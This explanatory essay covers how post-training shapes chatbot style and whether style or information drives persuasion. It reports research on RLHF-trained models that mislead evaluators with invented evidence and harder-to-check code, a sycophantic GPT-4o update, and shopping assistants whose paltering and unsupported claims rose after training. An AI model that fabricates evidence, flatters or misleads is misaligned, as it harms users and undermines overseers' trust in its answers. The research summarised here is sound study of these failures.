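# How post-training shapes the style of chatbot text, and how that text persuades people

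## How a chatbot gets its style

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which developers turn into an assistant in post-training. They train it on example answers, then adjust it to produce more of the kinds of answers that people or other models score highly. Post-training shapes much of what readers recognise as chatbot prose, including the headings and bullet points, the warm opening and the uniformly confident tone. People now ask chatbots about health, work and politics, and researchers have begun to ask whether the answers change what readers believe. Any change might come from the style of the writing, the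 information in it, or both.

### One question at three stages

A base model continues text, and questions on the web often appear in lists of other questions. If the text is "How can I improve my sleep quality?", a likely continuation is more questions, such as how many hours of sleep an adult needs or why people wake at night. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has post-trained several openly published models, notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a base model may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

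He also gives a real example. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered the same prompt in two sentences that gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

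The first step of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the errors on the answer, not the question. Stronger language models now write most of the examples, which people used to write. After this step, the model replies to the sleep question. Lambert's example of a simple reply is a single sentence that recommends going to bed at the same time each night, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark.

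Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. The model writes whole answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert's richer example has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day, a one-line rule to remember, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. He uses the two examples to show a difference in format and does not link either to a particular stage of one model's training.

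Lambert's book compares how two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The version with a further round of preference training wrote an introduction, a five-item numbered list with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications, a numbered list of challenges and a closing paragraph. The developers had used a variant of preference training that controls for length. Lambert describes the information in the two answers as similar, but the longer one adds a technique, a field of application and a worry about misuse. Because the answers differ in both form and content, it is hard to tell which of the two affected a reader.

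### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's ability to compare two answers and pick one, even when no one can write a formula for a good answer. Choosing between two answers about sleep, for example, is easier than writing a good one from scratch.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the training method that OpenAI later used, with small changes in data collection, for the first ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Other developers show raters two answers at a time and sometimes ask how strongly they prefer one. Ordinary users also do some of this work. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning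 from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen asking the user to choose between two responses, and they presume that the choice is used to train a later reward model.

Raters pick the better of two answers, even though both may be wrong. Their choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Two raters in that project agreed about 73% of the time, whereas random choices would agree 50% of the time. Lodoen and Orchard report a figure of 63% for Anthropic's raters.

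The next step is to fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The numbers have to predict the raters' choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

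Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at three points it is 95%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, the training procedure computes the probability the model gave to the rater's choice in each pair, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. Suppose the model scored A one point above B. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the total penalty over tens of thousands of prompts (33,000 in the 2022 work). The fit is never perfect. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained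 on, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters.

So the score measures how likely these particular raters are to prefer an answer over another. Accuracy affects the score only as far as raters notice it and care about it. Any biases in their choices, including a preference for longer answers, also affect the score.

### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, the developers return to the assistant. They want answers that score well, but they don't want the model to wander too far from its starting point in search of points. The objective is:

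maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt, and y is an answer that the model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- E is the average over many prompts and answers.
- π is the model in training, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model.
- D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. For each answer π writes, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, then average.
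- β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets it chase the score.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained hard enough against it will find high-scoring answers that read badly. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered results on several standard language tests.

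The objective can make a model use a style almost every time, even when raters only moderately prefer it. Its exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the sleep question has only two possible answers, a plain paragraph and a formatted list, and the SFT model writes the list 10% of the time. Raters prefer the list in 73% of comparisons, so it scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, a fully trained model writes the list 45% of the time. At 0.25 the share is 86%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. Real models have far more than two possible answers and training stops short of the exact solution, but the general tendency is the same. It would also apply to a reassuring or confident tone. The reward r need not come from raters' approval. A developer could instead reward measured attitude change, which would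 train the model to persuade.

### Other methods, and who uses them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. The exact solution gives the trained model's probabilities in terms of the scores, and DPO rearranges it to give the scores in terms of the probabilities. The developers substitute these expressions for rA and rB in the Bradley-Terry formula, then train the assistant directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute.

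In AI feedback, a language model instead of a person compares the two answers and picks one, often using written criteria. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are consistent but have a lot. If the judging model tends to pick answers written in a certain style, that bias will recur across its comparisons.

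Developers use written character guidelines, which describe how the assistant should behave, to produce or judge training data. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles, and a model also uses a principle to pick the better of two answers. OpenAI publishes similar guidelines, called the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to refer to its written policies.

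Open projects are the clearest about the methods they use now. According to Lambert, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO for Olmo 3 in 2025, and so did Hugging Face for SmolLM 3. NVIDIA reports a mix of human comparisons and AI feedback. Anthropic released a new constitution alongside Claude Opus 4.5, and Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, has said that the document guides supervised training. These accounts don't give a full recipe for ChatGPT or Claude, and the balance of human and machine preferences used to train them is not public.

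Preference training is also no longer central to post-training. Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe the change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Developers followed a single pipeline in 2022, added DPO in 2024, and moved to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025, which rewards answers a program can check, such as the result of a sum. In 2026, several developers train specialist models separately and then distil them into one. Developers still use preference data, however. The final training stage of DeepSeek's R1, the best-documented reasoning model of 2025, combined checkable rewards with preference reward models.

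### Style, fluency and persuasion

These words run together in ordinary talk, and the research depends on keeping them apart.

Style covers the features of a text that can change while its claims stay the same, such as wording, length, layout, tone and expressed confidence. Length counts as style only when the extra words add no claims, which is often the case in chatbot answers. Researchers can measure much of style by counting such features. *Do LLMs write like humans?*, as summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), gave language models the first 500 words of human texts to continue and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The post-trained models used present participial clauses (as in "smiling at the crowd, she left") two to five times as often as people did. The Llama base models came closer to human writing than their post-trained versions. Milička,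 Marklová and Cvrček, in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), also found that a base model was nearest to human style overall. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), the same team stresses that models differ from one another and by genre, so there is no single "AI language".

Post-training can remove formatting and em dashes as well as add them. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model on ten essay topics. The base version produced 28 pieces of markdown formatting (the symbols behind headings, bold type and lists) and four em dashes, while the post-trained version produced five pieces of formatting and no em dashes. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that the effect depends on how the model is post-trained. All these comparisons also treat post-training as a single step, so they can't show whether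 a feature comes from SFT or RLHF.

Post-training changes more than style. Lambert agrees that preference training is largely about style, but notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics raises scores across a range of reasoning tests. Lambert therefore rejects some researchers' broader claim that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a format. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the models Ouyang and colleagues trained made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the base model they started from. Comparing how convincing people find a base model and its post-trained version therefore does not isolate the effect of style.

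Fluency has two meanings. A model's fluency is its ability to write grammatical, connected sentences. *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book course, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, explains that this ability comes from pretraining. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a text, and people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Clear layout and familiar words may make a text easier to take in, but the same page can be easy for a nurse and hard for a teenager, so researchers have to measure processing fluency in readers rather than infer it from the text.

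Persuasion is a change in a person's attitude that a message or conversation causes. How well a text reads doesn't determine whether it persuades, since a clumsy text can change minds with a fact the reader didn't know. Lodoen and Orchard contend that RLHF makes chatbots more persuasive, partly because readers take natural-sounding text with no visible author to be neutral. Their paper is a rhetorical analysis and doesn't measure attitudes, so testing the claim requires an experiment.

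### How a persuasion experiment works

In the usual experiment, participants read a statement, such as "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", and rate their agreement from 0 (none at all) to 100 (complete). The researchers then randomly assign them to groups. One group talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge. The control group talks with the chatbot about something unrelated or has no conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statement again.

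Suppose the first group's average moves from 45 to 57 and the control group's from 45 to 47. The persuasion effect is the first change minus the second, 12 − 2, or 10 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes the drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice. Participants in the first group may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The subtraction doesn't remove that bias, because the control group saw no argument.

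An average shift of ten points is a tenth of the whole scale. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. The average would be the same if everyone moved by 10 points, or if one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Whether a shift changes someone's side also depends on where they start. Going from 45 to 55 takes a person from mild opposition to mild support, but someone who goes from 20 to 30 is still opposed. The figure also describes only what people say shortly after a conversation. Finding out whether the shift lasts a month takes a second survey, and finding out whether it changes a vote or a purchase takes a different kind of study.

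An experiment with one chatbot and one control group shows only that the conversation persuaded people. To test the effect of style, researchers need at least two groups who receive the same claims in different wording, tone or layout. To test the effect of information, they need to vary the number or quality of the claims while keeping the style the same. The second test is harder to set up with a post-trained model because style and information tend to change together, as they did in the two Tülu answers.

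## The case that post-training teaches models to sound right

One explanation of why chatbot text persuades is that post-training makes answers more convincing whether or not they are true. Raters have minutes to judge an answer and often know little about its subject, so they rely on signs of quality they can check quickly, such as confidence, detail and tidy organisation. The reward model learns their mistakes too. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which discusses false positives in AI-assisted science, argues more generally that looking convincing is useful evidence as long as it is correlated with being sound, and that training a model to produce what a human judge finds plausible breaks the correlation.

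*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument more precise by distinguishing three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. The human reward is a person's judgement of the answer under time pressure. The training reward is an automatic score, usually from a reward model, that substitutes for that person's judgement. Developers want correct answers and can sometimes measure the human reward, but they optimise the training reward.

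A flawed training reward doesn't always mislead people. In one earlier case, researchers trained a model to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure, but the summaries were barely readable, so the problem was obvious. Errors are harder to catch when the training reward and the human judge share the same weakness, because the flawed answers then look right to the judge. Wen and colleagues call this result "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended").

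Post-training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Suppose the SFT model is right half the time and argues strongly for one answer in ten, whether the answer is right or wrong. The reward model adds one point for a strong argument and nothing for a correct answer. With β at 0.25, strongly argued answers rise from 10% to 86% of the total, as the formatted lists did in the sleep example, but the model is still right only half the time. Strongly argued wrong answers rise from 5% of the total to 43%. If the reward model also added a point for correctness, the same training would raise accuracy from 50% to 98%. The case therefore depends on how many errors the raters, and the reward model fitted to their choices, can detect.

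### The reading and programming experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

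The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on example answers, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, and then applied RLHF to each. For reading, they tried two reward models. They trained one on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests. The resulting score correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

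The final judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, who assessed the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience, who assessed the programs. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

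| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs, while correctness barely improved. Correctness fell slightly in the Chatbot Arena run, by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses the result. The last column gives the false positive rate, which covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase means that the wrong answers had become more convincing. Evaluators also did poorly before RLHF, with error rates above 40% in the reading task. After training with the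 task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible people don't explain it either, since error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every run. Their confidence in wrong answers also rose. In the reading task, more of them marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the students knew how easy bugs are to miss. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence figures as true probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.

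The answers show how the model misled people. Before RLHF, it often argued for one option and drifted into defending the other, or invented evidence that had little to do with the question. Afterwards, it argued consistently and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. False information helped persuade the evaluator, so the effect found in the study can't be attributed to style alone.

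The programming results are also hard to explain by processing fluency. After RLHF, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. Evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the mistake.

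### Training on a correct reward

Any further training might have made the models more misleading, whatever the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the true reward, which gave the reading model points only for choosing the right answer and the programming model points only for passing every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. The programming evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In the reading task, the model's explanations remained unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model without making its mistakes much more persuasive, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger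 rise in false positives in the main experiment.

For the reading task, though, the two rewards differed in more than accuracy, because the correct reward ignored the argument and so didn't train the model to argue well. The comparison shows that rewarding convincing arguments produces convincing arguments, some for wrong answers. It doesn't show what would happen if careful raters judged both the answer and the argument.

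### The dispute over the set-up

This was an early result from small models on two narrow tasks. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the study's code and concludes that bugs may explain a significant part of the result.

Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading task, in which the training code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that they did not in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. So in most cases the assistant had to guess, and the reward model could judge only how the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the resulting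 models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

With the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward, they too found that the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the assistant and the reward model, so that the reward model could check arguments against it. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. They also asked the assistant to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. After these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

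The critics also tried their new model and instructions with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the score rose. Changing the model and instructions was enough to remove the original pattern, which complicates their claim that the missing text entirely explains it. Even when their model was right 72% of the time, they couldn't tell whether people found its wrong answers more convincing than before, because they recruited no human evaluators.

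The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics didn't retrain the programming model. In an earlier version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

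In that earlier version, Wen and colleagues reply that shortening inputs is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a rater with no time to check a long source. They now describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to study a particular fault, and they stand by the word "unintended", though they accept that others may define it differently. A reader objects in a comment under the post that the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and that other researchers cite it that way. The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the assistant. Raters do skip long sources, but a developer has little reason to train an assistant on questions about a story it can't see. The reading figures therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

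The critics accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model extremely sycophantic. It replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

Recent experiments measure sycophancy rather than evaluators' mistakes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers trained a model with a deliberately flawed reward. The model then wrongly agreed about 48% of the time, almost exactly as often as before training, so the reward preserved the fault but didn't worsen it. When the researchers labelled the training examples by how strict the evaluator was, the average fell to about 22%, although three of the nine training runs kept the original tendency. *FIGS* (2026),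 which used simulated users and an AI judge, found that sycophancy persists in models from 2026, with rates of about 40% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It doesn't compare these models with earlier stages of their training, so post-training may not be the cause. Neither experiment repeats the 2024 human study on a newer model.

### Indifference to truth

A model might give a false answer because it has the facts wrong, or because training has made what it says depend less on the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to separate these two causes. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. He distinguished it from lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

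Their Bullshit Index compares a model's belief in each of a set of statements with what it asserts:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

- μ₁ is the average belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the statements that the model asserts are true.
- μ₀ is the average belief in the statements that it asserts are false.
- σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs.
- q is the share of statements that the model asserts are true.

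The quantity r is the correlation between belief and assertion. To estimate belief, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and use the probability it gives to the answer "true". Suppose a shopping assistant gives four statements about a phone probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is 0.01. If it also asserts the third, to please the customer, the index rises to 0.35. If it lies consistently, denying the first two and asserting the others, the index is again 0.01, because the formula ignores the sign of r. The researchers check the sign separately to tell lying from honesty.

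They tested models from their earlier work, versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B trained with RLHF to satisfy shoppers. In each scenario, a shopper wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant had information that showed the cheapest option had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't settle the question. The table shows how often the Llama 3 assistant claimed that the feature was present.

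| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The models' internal estimates had not worsened by a similar amount, so Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than less able to identify it. That conclusion assumes that the multiple-choice probabilities are a fair measure of belief. The training was also an unusually strong test of the argument because it rewarded immediate satisfaction, and a shopper who is falsely told that a phone has the right screen will be satisfied until it arrives.

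The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression, as when a salesperson praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Unverified claims are confident assertions without support. All four became more common in the shopping task after RLHF, with paltering up 57.8% and unverified claims up 55.6%. The increases were smaller on a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios (8 to 10%) and on political questions (4 to 10%).

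An AI judge assigned these labels, and people found the categories hard to apply. Agreement among human labellers was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge matched their majority view 70 to 90% of the time. Prompts, as well as RLHF, can increase this kind of language. When the researchers asked commercial models to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests, all four kinds increased without further training.

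The researchers then estimated how much each kind of language harmed the decisions that evaluators made after talking with the assistant. Paltering did the most damage after RLHF, and its estimated harm nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's measure of benefit to the shopper. Empty rhetoric, the category closest to pure style, had no significant effect before or after training. The assistant hurt shoppers by mentioning facts selectively and making unsupported claims. RLHF can therefore make a model more misleading by changing the information it gives, even if the style of its text has little effect.

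### Persuasion built into the procedure

Lodoen and Orchard base their analysis on procedural rhetoric, the media scholar Ian Bogost's idea that rules and processes, like words and images, can persuade people. They first apply it to RLHF, where raters' choices set a standard for natural-sounding language. Each answer then reinforces that standard for users, who can't see who the raters were or what they valued.

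Their second example is looking something up. A search for "penguins" returns pages of sources, and the user has to decide which to read and trust. A chatbot selects and summarises the information for the user, which encourages them to accept its answer without comparing sources. They also discuss companion apps, whose programmed responses, such as comforting a sad user or returning affection, may shape what people expect from human relationships.

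This argument covers a kind of influence that experiments on single messages miss. Someone might finish a conversation about penguins with the same opinions as before but a stronger habit of asking one source. The role of RLHF is less clear, because a model trained only on example answers could also reply in one finished paragraph. Some of the influence therefore comes from the chat format. Lodoen and Orchard acknowledge that they couldn't confirm that companion apps use RLHF, although the maker of one, Replika, announced in 2023 that it planned to use it.

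### From judging answers to changing opinions

Misleading someone about a reading question is a kind of persuasion, because the person ends up believing something false about the story. But the evaluators had no reason to care which answer was right and no earlier opinion to give up. Someone who has paid to park in the city centre for years already has views about charging drivers to enter it, and might find an argument for the charge well written and accurate but still oppose it.

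Wen and colleagues' experiment also had no control group. It shows that arguments written after RLHF misled people more often than those written before it, but not how many evaluators would have picked the wrong answer without reading an argument.

Training for approval can also conflict with persuasion. Raters tend to reward answers that match what they already believe. If the driver asks a chatbot about the charge, a model trained for approval may do best by agreeing that it is unfair. That could make the driver more certain, but it wouldn't change the driver's mind. To win support for the charge, the model would have to disagree with the driver and risk a lower rating. Higher approval from raters therefore doesn't guarantee a larger persuasion effect.

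Defenders of the view can answer that once a model has learned to argue consistently and produce plausible evidence for a wrong answer, it could use those skills to argue for a political position when a user or company instructs it to. Researchers could test this by having one model argue for the same position before and after RLHF, then comparing how much each version changes readers' attitudes relative to a control group.

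## The case that information, not polish, changes minds

The rival explanation is that chatbots persuade because they produce many relevant claims quickly and people respond to evidence, and that confident wording and tidy layout add little. For example, a driver who opposes a charge for entering the city centre may never have seen a figure for how much traffic it would remove, or heard where the money would go. A chatbot can supply both in seconds and answer the driver's next objection with more information.

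Experiments around recent elections support this. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. The chatbots' most common tactic was to be polite and offer evidence, and those told not to use facts were far less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, says this contradicts the common belief in political psychology that people ignore facts that clash with their party loyalties. But a bot that has to avoid facts will also write in a different style, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of facts.

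Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since believers have a reputation for dismissing evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking with a chatbot that answered believers with facts reduced their belief for at least two months. Costello and other colleagues have since found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the method doesn't depend on the conclusion being true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite both results and put the information view to a more demanding test.

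### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The researchers, most of them at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three followed the usual design and covered ten UK policy positions. Participants exchanged typed messages with either a human or an AI and didn't know which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuading AIs were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to persuade by providing information.

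| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 online workers and ran for four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

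The most persuasive of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Among participants who started out opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. However, the medium favoured the AI, because canvassers who normally meet people in person had to type, and the chat platform stopped them from pasting in prepared text or writing while they waited for a reply.

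The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

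The donation results support the information view less strongly than the attitude results do. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including emotional appeals and requests for commitment, so facts may not have been decisive. Earlier work by some of the same researchers also found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

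Most of the change in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

### Holding the AI to human output

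The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the AIs in the second experiment write as little and as slowly as the debaters.

Delaying the replies was easy, but shortening them took some work, because some models kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

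new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

- E is the average length they wanted, 51 words.
- M is the model's average so far.
- p is the share of the planned conversations already collected.

If a model has averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its target for the second half is 41. The final average across models was 55 words.

Under this limit, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Coaching did much less to close the gap. The debaters' effect rose by one point, which could be chance, after they spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

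Participants also rated their partners. Under the limit, scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Scores for feeling understood fell by 6.8 and for enjoyment by 6.4, while scores for how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. If the AI's advantage had come from warmth, feeling understood and enjoyment should have fallen most. But these ratings are impressions, and a long, well-organised reply might seem to contain stronger arguments than it does.

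### What the number of claims explains

The limit reduced words, speed and claims together, so the researchers counted the claims separately. An automated system identified every checkable statement and looked it up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion effects. In a statistical model that included both the number of words and the number of claims, claims were the better predictor.

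The number of claims also accounts for much of the gap between AI and humans. If both made the same number of claims, humans would trail AI by an estimated 0.9 points, excluding the restricted AI. The margin of error runs from 3.0 points behind to 1.1 ahead, so something other than claims could still explain half of the usual lead. The 89% figure describes group averages, and individual responses are much harder to predict. The researchers also didn't assign people to hear more or fewer claims at a fixed length, which would be the direct test.

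In the study, coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies that coached debaters made four or five. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were, which doesn't fit well with the idea that information changes minds. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or claims are only part of the explanation.

The total number of claims seems to matter more than how densely a text packs them. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted one about 350, estimated by multiplying the average length of a reply by the average number of replies. The unrestricted AI made roughly two claims per 100 words and the restricted one more than three, yet the unrestricted AI changed more minds.

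The study also gives some evidence that confident style isn't the cause. The AI used fewer intensifying words, such as "absolutely", than the human persuaders did, although it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences didn't reduce the AI's lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given reader, or readers may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The third possibility fits poorly with the information view, because a driver who is impressed that the chatbot made twelve points about the charge, without weighing any of them, is responding to something close to style.

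### When a page of text does as well

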